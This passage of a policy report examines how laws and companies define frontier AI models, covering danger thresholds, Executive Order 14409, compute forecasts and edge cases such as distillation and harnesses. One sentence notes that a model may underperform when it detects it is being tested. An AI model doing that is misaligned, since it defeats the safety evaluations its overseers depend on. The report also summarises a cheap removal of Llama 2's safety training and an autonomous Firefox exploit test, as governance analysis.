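Google DeepMind's cyber threshold depends on how much harm a model would add, while OpenAI's depends on what the model can do, so a model could cross OpenAI's High threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's policy used to list cyberattacks as a possible danger but never settled on a threshold. Anthropic later dropped the category from the policy, though it still tests its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks.

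A clearly worded threshold can still be hard to apply. Anthropic tested whether its models helped people write better protocols for biological work, and set a twofold improvement as its warning level. Claude Opus 4 improved scores by a factor of 1.82 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 1.97. Anthropic judged the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and Anthropic gave no margins of error, so these differences may be noise. A model may also perform below its real ability if it detects that it is being tested.

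Because of such doubts, companies often act before they have proof. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4 as having crossed CB-1 because it could not rule this out, and OpenAI classified GPT-5 as High in biology as a precaution. Classifying models by dangers that have not been ruled out is close to the approach of Anderljung and colleagues, who in 2023 defined frontier models as those that "could" be dangerous.

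Companies apply these thresholds to their leading models to decide on safeguards, not to define a frontier model. Unlike a record, a threshold doesn't move when competitors improve, so a model that can help someone build a weapon stays in the category when better models appear.

### Executive Order 14409

In June 2026 a United States executive order based an official category of AI models on a danger test. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, the order was clearly a response to Mythos Preview and similar models. In April, Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers.

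The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the text of Executive Order 14409, gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for testing the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of the federal cybersecurity agency CISA and others. The order contains no score, compute figure or comparison with other models. Read literally, it would cover a model that trailed its rivals in everything except hacking, but not one that was highly dangerous only in biology.

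The order also called for a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner receives the model, and the two sides can choose those partners together. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing, and it creates no right that a company could enforce in court.

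Little else is public. The order lets officials share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". IAPS, a think tank, noted that the order does not specify the factors behind the threshold or how much of them the government will disclose. A White House official told Axios that the framework was ready by the deadline, which the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives as 1 August. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The government then decided to give the details only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

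People briefed on the framework described a definition that differs from the order's. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), from 4 August, reports that a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk. This definition combines a model's capability rank with its danger. It also excludes open models, although releasing a model openly can raise the expected harm from a given ability. The framework apparently does not define "state-of-the-art" clearly. In September, a second Axios *Scoop* (2026) listed the definition among the unresolved questions, and one source compared it to the government telling industry "you know what I mean".

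The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes covered models as those that match or exceed today's most advanced ones, but this is the Bletchley wording and does not appear in the order.

### The dispute over secret criteria

The main argument for keeping the test secret is that a public one would help attackers. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, opposes the arrangement but accepts that classification keeps adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. Secrecy also prevents developers from training on the test questions, as they can with public benchmarks. And a secret test can use information that only the government has. In a statement quoted in IBM's *White House order creates classified benchmark for advanced AI models*, Chris Lehane of OpenAI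 praised the order partly because the government understands security threats and has access to classified systems that companies lack.

Hickok objects that nobody outside the process can check it. The order requires no unclassified report to Congress and gives the government's audit office no role, and she sees no way to obtain the criteria or results through freedom of information requests. Smaller companies and researchers cannot find out how officials set the threshold or whether they apply it consistently. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, adds that a classified threshold moves decisions about access to AI out of open politics.

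Secrecy may also distort competition. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that critics warn the government may be quietly deciding which companies get a head start. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that groups from both left and right want the framework published, and that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Register that the government's role in choosing early partners could be used against companies in conflict with the administration. At the time, Anthropic was suing over the defence department's decision to label it a supply chain risk.

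The arguments for secrecy apply mostly to the test questions and the vulnerabilities behind them, and are much weaker for the definition itself. OpenAI publishes a description of its High and Critical cyber thresholds without publishing every test, and the government could do the same. It could also publish how many models it had reviewed and how many it had found to be covered. Developers would then know roughly what to expect, without attackers learning much of use.

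### Designations since June

The government does not appear to have publicly named any model as a covered frontier model. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the administration nor the companies have to publish results or even disclose that a review took place. The government may therefore have designated some models in private. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company had submitted its Astra model and that the process was "productive". In the remarks CBS News quotes, he did not say whether Astra met the threshold. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said outsiders did not know which models it covers.

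Another source of public information has shrunk. Gizmodo's *White House defangs AI testing unit at the worst possible time* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main AI testing unit, to pause public reports on its model reviews while the order took effect.

The government has restricted leading models by other means. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 12 June and lifted them on 30 June. The Center for American Progress, where Conner works, calls the result a de facto licensing system. As evidence, it also cites OpenAI's decision, at the government's request, to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. The administration approved a broad launch of GPT-5.6 in early July,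 more than three weeks before the deadline for officials to define "covered frontier model".

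## How the category changes as systems improve

GPT-4 was the most capable language model for almost a year after its release in March 2023. By mid-2026, anyone could download a better one for free. Whether GPT-4 still counts as a frontier model depends on whether the threshold rises as other models improve.

With a fixed threshold, such as 10^26 operations, models that cross it remain in the category and new ones keep joining, unless someone amends the threshold. A relative threshold changes with the largest training run. If it covers every model within a factor of ten of that run, for example, older models drop out as developers train larger ones. Epoch AI's database labels a model "frontier" if it was among the top five by training compute when it was released, so the standard for new models rises but no model loses its status.

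### Forecasts for fixed thresholds

The number of models above a fixed threshold tends to grow over time. Epoch AI found 11 models above 10^23 FLOP in 2020 and 81 by 2024. By May 2025 it knew of at least 324, although some of that increase probably came from a more thorough search.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would pass the higher training compute thresholds that laws use. They used Epoch AI's records of notable models to build scenarios for how future releases would be distributed across levels of training compute, then simulated releases up to 2028 and counted the models above each threshold. They expect 103 to 306 models above the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26. Each range has a 90% chance of containing the true number, if their assumptions hold.

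They also expect each year to bring more new models above a fixed threshold than the year before. If the largest training run grows fivefold each year, a threshold set at the size of today's largest run will be a fifth of the maximum after one year and a twenty-fifth after two. Few developers can train a model near the maximum size, but many more can afford one a twenty-fifth as large.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts from money. It estimates how much a developer will invest in the cluster of chips for the largest run, and converts that into compute with a version of the hardware method:

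largest run = (investment ÷ cost per chip) × speed achieved per chip × duration

The cluster that trained Grok 3 cost an estimated $4 billion. At $36,000 per H100, including servers and networking, that would buy about 111,000 chips. They would perform about 3.8 × 10^26 operations in 100 days at 40% of peak speed, fairly close to Epoch AI's estimate of 4.6 × 10^26 for Grok 3.

Epoch AI then projects each factor forward. In its median scenario, investment grows about 3x a year, the computation a dollar buys about 1.3x, and the duration of the largest run about 1.13x. Together these multiply compute by roughly 4.4 each year, close to the historical trend of 4.6x that the scenario follows. Epoch AI next spreads the expected number of notable models across compute levels below the largest run, in a pattern based on releases since 2010, and counts those above the threshold.

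| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Of these, above 10% of the largest run | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 | About 10 | About 30 | About 80 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

Even in the conservative scenario, where investment stops growing after developers finish the clusters already under construction, 61 models exceed California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP by 2030. In the median scenario, that amount of training compute, which was at the frontier in 2025, is about average for a notable model in 2030.

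The median projection is broadly consistent with Kumar and Manning's range. But both forecasts rely on the same database, so their agreement is limited evidence that either is right. Epoch AI also tested its method by using data up to 2022 to predict the number of new models in 2024, and was wrong by an average of 5 models across four thresholds. With data only up to 2019, the average error was 8.5 models.

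The number of models a law covers could be higher than these forecasts, because Epoch AI counts only notable models and treats versions built on the same main training run as one. For example, DeepSeek's V3 and R1 count as one model, although R1 was much better at reasoning. A law that treated each major version as a separate model would cover more.

### Actual counts

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it believed were trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. It thought another 22 were below that level but could not rule them out. It does not seem to have published a full recount in 2026.

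The actual count is harder to establish at 10^26 FLOP. In the median scenario, ten models would exceed this threshold by the start of 2026. Epoch AI's published estimates place only a few above it, including Grok 3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4. Opus 4 is doubtful, because Epoch AI thinks it probably used between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI puts GPT-5 below the threshold, at 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP. It has no figure for most of the closed models released since, so the true number could be well above three.

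The median forecast may be too high, however. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the largest run had kept growing 4.6x a year after Grok 3, it would have passed 5 × 10^27 FLOP by then. A developer may have trained a model that large without disclosing it. But Transformer reports that GPT-4.5's disappointing reception added to doubts inside AI companies about larger pre-training runs, and Anthropic says most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP. If other companies have made similar choices, the count at the start of 2027 may be closer to the conservative scenario's 10 than to 30.

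### A threshold tied to the largest run

Kumar and Manning also forecast how many models would meet a relative threshold, set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. Their median forecast is 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35. The number stays fairly steady because the threshold rises with the largest run.

The table applies this rule to GPT-4 and Grok 3, using Epoch AI's estimates.

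| Largest known run | Compute | Relative threshold | GPT-4 | Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^24 | Qualifies | Not yet released |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra, December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 5.0 × 10^24 | Qualifies | Not yet released |
| Grok 3, February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 4.6 × 10^25 | Drops out | Qualifies |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 | Out | Qualifies |

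Under a relative compute threshold, one company's decision to train a much larger model can release its competitors from regulation even though their models have not changed. When xAI released Grok 3, GPT-4 would have left the category, along with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, which each used about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released the same month, would never have qualified because it used about 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, even though it was Anthropic's new flagship and one of the strongest models available.

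The relative threshold also stops rising when the largest training run stops growing. Based on the known figures, it would have stayed at 5 × 10^25 FLOP from July 2025 until at least September 2026, while the leading models improved considerably. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from April 2026, used 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about a fiftieth of Grok 4's compute. It scores 149.7 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the combined benchmark score described earlier, against 147.1 for Grok 4. The margins of error overlap, but the scores suggest that DeepSeek-V4-Pro is at least roughly as capable as Grok 4, even though its estimated compute is far below the relative threshold and just below the European one.

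The number of models the rule covers at once depends on whether models can lose their status. Suppose 15 models qualify each year. If they keep the status permanently, the category has 60 members after four years. Suppose instead that a model loses the status when its training run is less than a tenth the size of the largest, and that the largest run grows fivefold a year. A model that starts as the largest then leaves the category after about 17 months, and one that starts at a fifth of the largest leaves after about five months. If new models are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from a tenth of the largest run to its full size, the category has about 11 members at any time.

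A regulator could supervise 11 models much more easily than several hundred. But the number would stay that low only if few developers kept up with the leader. In Epoch AI's aggressive scenario, 56 of the models released in 2030 alone are trained with more than a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run.

### Dependence on private figures

A company can use its own records to check whether its model meets a fixed compute threshold. To apply a relative threshold, it also needs to know how much compute the largest training run used, which that run's developer may keep secret.

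Public estimates are too uncertain to fill the gap. Epoch AI labels its estimate for Grok 4 "speculative", which, taken at face value, means the model could have used up to about 31 times as much compute as estimated, or 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP. The relative threshold would then be 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP, and Grok 3 would not qualify either. When Epoch AI checked its estimates from benchmark scores against known figures, they were wrong by an average factor of 2.2. An error of that size in the leader's compute could raise the threshold from 5 × 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, or lower it to 2.3 × 10^25, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet would qualify.

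A regulator could solve much of this problem by requiring every large developer to report its compute confidentially. It could then publish the threshold once a year without naming the company whose training run it was based on. Developers would know whether they were above the threshold, but it would fall behind between updates. If the largest run grew fivefold during the year, a threshold set at 10% of the largest run would equal only 2% of it by the end of the year. The regulator would also need powers over foreign developers, or it might miss the largest run.

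### Turnover among the most capable models

A relative threshold based on capability avoids most of these problems, because outsiders can test released models. But the leader changes often. GPT-4 topped the ECI for 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024. Between then and June 2026, 17 models took the lead, starting with Claude 3 Opus, and held it for a median of about seven weeks. Of these 17, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, at 98 days.

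o1-mini was in second place, leading for 96 days from September 2024. Epoch AI thinks this small model was probably trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. If so, the world's most capable model by this index was below both the European and Californian compute thresholds for three months.

Epoch AI counts any increase in the top estimated score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error. In its July 2026 figures, Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 when it came out in June, but GPT-5.5 Pro was already at 161.3. Fable 5 therefore never led the index, although the 0.3-point difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in either score.

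The list of record holders can also change when Epoch AI recalculates the index. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, two weeks after Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex came out.

| Model | Score in the May 2026 data | Score in the July 2026 data |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.3 | 155.6 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 155.9 | 155.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 155.1 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro set a record on release under the May figures, but not under the July revision, in which it did not beat either of the other two models. Epoch AI says such revisions rarely change the rankings significantly. Most readers would not be affected by this one, but it would matter a great deal to Google if legal duties applied only to record holders.

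Seven weeks is also too short for most legal procedures. In the European Union, a provider whose model the Commission has designated must wait six months before requesting a reassessment. By then the lead would typically have changed three or four times. A workable rule therefore has to cover models near the leader as well as the leader.

### Open-weight models and the meaning of "near"

The limit on how far a frontier model may trail the leader matters most for open-weight models, which usually trail the best closed ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI researchers Edwards and Emberson found that the best open-weight models had lagged the frontier by an average of four months since January. The gap in ECI scores averaged 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. If the leader scored 80% on a benchmark as steep as the one in the earlier examples, an open-weight model 8 ECI points behind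 would score about 64%.

To measure the lag, they took the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. Because scores are uncertain, they recalculated the index many times on random samples of the benchmark results. An open model counted as having caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5% of these recalculations.

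That test is generous to the open model. Requiring its estimated score to be higher than the older leader's raised the lag to six months. The 8-point gap supports the longer figure. Epoch AI finds that the leading score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, and at that rate 8 points take a little over six months. The true lag may be longer, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, and the closed companies sometimes have stronger models that they have not released.

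A definition limited to models within 5 points of the leader would therefore usually exclude every open-weight model, but a 10-point limit would usually include the best of them. In June 2026, for instance, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that scores 152.7, 8.6 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro. The "match or exceed" wording of the Bletchley and Seoul texts, read strictly, would exclude it. The Frontier Model Forum's rule would probably include it, because a model only has to outperform those that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months, and the leading score a year earlier was between about 147 and 150.

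These definitions treat a gap of a few months very differently, but the gap may make little difference to risk. Suppose a closed model becomes able to do something dangerous in January. If open-weight models follow at the average lag, one will reach the same general level between May and July, though a particular dangerous ability may spread faster or more slowly than overall capability. By then, closed models will have improved again, so a strict relative definition would exclude the open model just as the dangerous ability became available to everyone. Users of the open model can remove its safeguards, and its developer cannot recall it.

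### When a model should leave the category

When a better model appears, the older one falls in rank but keeps all its capabilities. If "frontier" means the best models currently available, GPT-4 left the category long ago, but if the label is meant to identify dangerous models, being overtaken is not enough reason to remove it.

There are practical reasons to let models leave the frontier category. Maldonado calls the cost of covering harmless models "a compliance tax" and argues that including too many makes it harder to distinguish frontier models from the much larger number of merely capable ones. An overtaken model may also add little risk, because someone who wants to misuse AI can switch to a better one.

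That last argument works only if the better model is as easy to misuse. The leading model may be available only to vetted customers, or may refuse dangerous requests and report suspicious users. An attacker may therefore find an open-weight model that is a year out of date more useful, because it has none of these restrictions once someone has removed its safeguards.

An old model can also become more useful after its release. Developers may build better tools around it, and cheaper computation lets more people run it. According to Epoch AI, the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. Most of this decline comes from newer, more efficient models, but those may also be behind the frontier and therefore outside a relative definition.

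Better defences are a sounder reason for removal. Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could find and fix vulnerabilities in their software before a public release. In June 2026, 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos Preview, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The timing suggests that AI contributed to the increase. As organisations fix these flaws, a model with the same hacking ability should find fewer ways into their systems. But disclosure alone doesn't protect anyone, because attackers can read the announcements too and many users are slow to install updates.

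To reduce harm, defences have to improve faster than access. In the earlier example of expected harm, a public model brought the yearly damage from one type of attack to $150 million. Software fixes that halved the success rate would reduce the damage to $75 million. But if the model became so cheap that the number of attempts doubled, the damage would return to $150 million.

Defences also improve at different speeds in different fields. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, but protecting a population against a new pathogen may require vaccines, stockpiles and better ventilation, which take months or years. A model could therefore stop being a serious cyber threat while remaining just as dangerous in biology.

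The European Commission says the set of models with systemic risk may change with the state of the art and with "potential societal adaptation" to more advanced models. Benchmark scores can show that newer models have overtaken an older one, but showing that society has adapted to what the older model can do requires evidence about defences, such as how quickly organisations fix vulnerabilities.

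Raising a fixed threshold to keep the category small has the same problem as removing overtaken models. If algorithms improve 3x a year, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2028 will be about as capable as one trained with 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP in 2025, which is several times more than any known training run that year used. A legislature that raised the threshold because too many models had crossed it would exempt models stronger than those it originally meant to cover. That could be reasonable if experience had shown such models to be safe, but the number of models isn't evidence of safety.

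A law could instead use a relative threshold to decide which new models need the closest examination, and a capability threshold to decide when the developer's duties end. A new model close to the leading one would undergo full testing. If the tests found no dangerous abilities, the model could leave the category at once. Otherwise, however many better models appeared, the developer would have to keep protecting the model against theft and reporting incidents until it withdrew the model or showed that defences against those abilities had become adequate. For an open-weight model, most of these duties would have to apply before release, because afterwards the developer can neither withdraw the model nor see how people use it.

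## Borderline systems and which side they fall on

Some systems meet one part of a definition and fail another. Examples include a model that leads the world in a single field, one that gained its abilities from a larger model, one that performs far better with the right software around it, and one that was never released outside the company that trained it. Former leading models are also hard to classify, because they can stay above a fixed threshold long after newer models have overtaken them.

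### Specialised models in biology

AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs published in 2024, predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and how they fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules. It is among the best tools in its field, but it can't answer a question in English or write a program.

Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners released in February 2025, works more like a language model. It treats DNA as text, with each chemical letter as a token, and learned by predicting the next letter in genomes from across the living world. It can write new sequences. It can also estimate whether a mutation is harmful, by comparing how probable the sequence is with and without the change. The largest version has 40 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on 9.3 trillion letters:

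6 × (40 × 10^9) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

This estimate of Evo 2's training compute is approximate because most of the model's layers use an operation that needs less computation than attention. It is 22 times the threshold that Executive Order 14110 set for biological models, but President Trump had revoked the order a month before the model's release. The estimate is less than a quarter of the European Union's threshold for systemic risk and about a forty-fifth of California's threshold. AlphaFold 3 used even less compute, probably under 10^23 FLOP.

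A much larger Evo 2 would probably also fall outside both laws. California's law covers only foundation models, which must be designed for general output. Evo 2 produces only DNA, although its developers call it a biological foundation model and its data is broad by the standards of biology. It also fails the European Commission's indicative test for a general-purpose model, because it can't generate language, or images or video from text. The systemic-risk category covers only general-purpose models, so it can't apply to Evo 2, whatever its compute.

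Anderljung and colleagues left narrow models to more targeted law, which for DNA models could mean requiring companies that make DNA to screen their orders. A general model needs wider testing because nobody can list in advance what it will be able to do. This argument holds only if the targeted rules exist. No American law appears to have applied a compute threshold to biological models since the order was revoked.

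Researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford have used Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that attack bacteria, and 16 of the designs produced working viruses. To reduce the danger to people, Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data. That protection is only partial. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black et al., 2025) reports that after Evo 2 was fine-tuned on 110 viruses that infect humans, it became better at predicting viral sequences that were not in its training data.

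A general-purpose AI agent can use a specialist biology model as a tool, and researchers have also joined the two kinds of model directly. *BioReason* (Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) connects the DNA model Evo 2 to a small Qwen language model so that the combination can explain in words how a genetic variant might cause disease. A larger combination of this kind could count as general-purpose in the European Union, where Annex XIII also lists biological sequences among the modalities the Commission may consider. The rules would then cover Evo 2 as a component of that combination, but not on its own.

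Developers can also adapt a general model for a specialised purpose. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers, and that in testing the model found 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. If it is a version of OpenAI's general GPT-6 models, as the name suggests, it can probably still write essays and solve equations. Thomson, the legal model, still scored 94.0 in mathematics in its developers' tests. The European definition is based on the range of tasks a model can do competently, so a general model still counts as general when its developer gives it a narrow purpose or restricts who can use it.

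### Inherited ability

A model's compute total counts the work done on that model, but the model can also benefit from work done on another. Distillation is the clearest case. During reinforcement learning, a large model tries many ways of solving a problem, and most of them fail. The developer can then train a small model to imitate the successful answers, which gives it the results of the search without repeating it.

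DeepSeek measured the effect in January 2025. It generated and selected about 800,000 training samples, most of them with the help of its R1 model, and fine-tuned several smaller open-weight models on them. One of these, Qwen2.5-32B, which has about 32 billion parameters, then solved 72.6% of the problems in the 2024 American mathematics competition on which DeepSeek had also tested R1-Zero. When DeepSeek instead trained the original Qwen2.5-32B by trial and error, using large-scale reinforcement learning without R1's answers, the model solved only 47.0%.

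Copying also took very little compute. Alibaba trained the original Qwen model on up to 18 trillion tokens, or about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. If the 800,000 samples averaged 5,000 tokens and the small model went through them twice, the fine-tuning took about 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP. Generating the samples would add about 3 × 10^20, or somewhat more counting the rejected ones. Together that is roughly 0.05% of the original training compute, so distillation barely changes the total that would be compared with any threshold.

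Adding the parent's training compute to the small model's total would often give absurd results. A developer might use a parent trained with 10^26 FLOP to train fifty small models, some of them weak enough to run on a phone, and all fifty would exceed California's threshold. New York dropped its clause on distilled models, and the European Commission does not require developers to count the parent's training. Testing the small model is a better way to find out how much of the parent's capability it inherited.

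Distillation seldom produces a new leading model. Chen and colleagues avoided large-scale distillation when they built Thomson because it requires a stronger teacher, which the student can rarely surpass. But the teacher may be an unreleased model, as Claude 3.5 Opus reportedly was for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic had a commercial reason to favour the smaller model. It charged $75 per million output tokens for Claude 3 Opus and $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Understanding AI. The best model on the market can then owe part of its ability to a training run that isn't counted in any public total.

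Developers can get around a threshold in at least four ways besides distillation, which *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* identified and Ansari (2026) lists in *Beyond Training*: fine-tuning a smaller pre-trained model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a small trained model into a larger one, and using an unusually large amount of compute when the model runs. A law can close the first three routes by counting the compute used in earlier training, as the European Commission does when a developer starts from existing parameters. Counting training compute doesn't close the fourth, because that route adds no training.

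Thomson shows how far fine-tuning can take a company with a modest budget. Chen and colleagues estimate that the final training run cost less than $450,000, and they never had more than 368 B200 chips. The whole programme, including staff, experts and earlier research, cost about $40 million. They call the result a "frontier model" and write that it makes up for as much as seven months of progress at the leading companies. Whether that label fits depends on the subject. Thomson's overall average was close to that of Claude Opus 4.8, and a law firm might reasonably call it a frontier model. A software company would not, because Thomson scored 39.9 in coding, against 57.4 for Opus 4.8 and 66.8 for Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI.

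### The one-third rule

A company that modifies another company's model can become legally responsible for the result. Under the AI Act, it becomes a provider if the change is significant enough. The Commission's guidelines suggest that a change qualifies if it used more than one third of the compute that went into training the original model.

Suppose a company further trains a model that was originally trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. If it adds 9 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of the original compute, it normally has no duties as a provider of the model. If it adds 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, more than a third, it becomes a provider, and the most demanding duties apply because the original model is above the threshold for systemic risk. If the original were an ordinary general-purpose model, the company would have to document only its own changes.

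| Original model | One third of its compute | Compute used for the modification | Does the modifier become a provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical model, 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 | 9 × 10^24 | No |
| The same model | 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Qwen3.5-397B, roughly 3.7 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 (Thomson) | No |
| Llama 2 70B, roughly 8.4 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^23 | About 1.6 × 10^20 (removal of safety training) | No |

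The third row depends on an estimate of Qwen's training compute. If a modifier does not know the original model's compute and cannot estimate it, the guidelines set the limit at one third of 10^25 FLOP for an original model with systemic risk, and one third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22, for one without. Thomson's 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP would be about 14 times the lower limit. If Thomson Reuters offered the model in the Union, its status could therefore depend on whether Qwen's compute could reasonably be estimated. It can be estimated to within a factor of a few, which is probably enough here.

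The last row is the most troubling. In 2023, Simon Lermen and colleagues removed most of the safety training from Llama 2 70B for less than $200, using a single graphics processor. At the prices and utilisation assumed in earlier calculations, that money buys about 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the compute that would make the modifier a provider. A change that makes a model much more willing to help with an attack can be among the cheapest to make. The rule is better at identifying companies that have added a lot of new knowledge or skill.

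The one-third figure is only indicative. The underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so the Commission could find that a smaller modification qualifies. Under the figure alone, several companies could also modify a model in turn without any of them qualifying. If five companies each added 9 × 10^24 FLOP to the model in the example, the total would rise from 3 × 10^25 to 7.5 × 10^25, though each would have added less than one third of the compute in the version it received.

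Under California's vetoed SB 1047, fine-tuning below a separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations would have created only a "covered model derivative", as *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* explains. The original developer would have been expected to guard against harm from derivatives as well. Someone would have been responsible for every version, but a company that published its weights would have had to answer for changes by strangers that it could not see or prevent.

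### Ability gained in use

A model with 50 billion active parameters needs about 2 × 10^15 FLOP of inference compute to write 20,000 tokens of reasoning and answer, assuming about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token. That is a tiny fraction of 10^25 FLOP, so a user could use much more inference compute and still stay below that figure.

The simplest way to spend it is to try again. If a model solves a problem with probability p, and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

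1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 64% chance of solving it at least once in twenty attempts, and more than 99% in a hundred. These figures assume that attempts are independent, which is not fully true because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. The user also has to recognise the right answer, which is much harder for a legal strategy than for a program that can be checked with tests.

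In November 2026, Epoch AI published a test in which its researchers had GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, attack Firefox. Browser developers publish the code of a security fix before every user has installed it, and the model used the fixes to work out the flaws. Without human help, and for about $1,000 per version, it built web pages that could read files on a visitor's computer and send them to an attacker in six recent versions of the browser. The researchers worked in an isolated environment and could not repeat the result with Google's Chrome. Even if all $1,000 had been spent on renting H100s at $1.80 an hour, it would have bought only about 8 × 10^20 FLOP at 40% utilisation, which is very little compute by the standards of a training run.

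Ansari finds that the European and American compute thresholds impose no obligation on inference. He gives the example of a capability that might need 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once, but only 10^24 in one that samples repeatedly or reasons for longer. He presents this hundredfold reduction as a possibility rather than a measured result, and it is most plausible for tasks whose answers a computer can check.

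Adding inference compute to the training total would not fix the thresholds, because a popular model would cross them without becoming more capable. If 100 million people each asked for ten answers of 2,000 tokens a day, the model with 50 billion active parameters would use 2 × 10^23 FLOP daily and reach 10^25 in 50 days. A legislator could instead limit the compute for a single task, but a developer can't know before release how much compute a customer will want to use.

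The software around a model, often called a harness, can matter even more. It gives the model its instructions, runs the tools it asks for and decides what to keep in view as a task goes on. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out, show how large the effect can be. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), which runs the test, reported them in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

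| Harness | What it does | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Treats every company's model alike | 62.7% |
| Provider Adapter | Uses features that OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view | 99.9% |

Both scores are from September 2026 and belong to the same model. The Foundation uses 62.7% when it compares companies, but a customer with OpenAI's software can get results closer to 99.9%.

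Whether to credit the model with the extra 37 points depends on how one thinks of ability. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki distinguishes creating an AI's latent capabilities, mainly in pre-training, from drawing them out later with prompts, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. On that view, the better harness drew out an ability Astra already had, and a regulator should classify the model by its best result. Ansari holds that an agent's capability lies as much in the surrounding software as in the model. The 99.9% result would then describe Astra and its harness together.

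Astra's two scores alone can't show whether Astra or the harness contributes more to the result. Running a much weaker model with the same features could help settle this for a particular test. If the weaker model also scored near 100%, the harness would account for most of the result. If it still failed, the ability would depend mainly on Astra.

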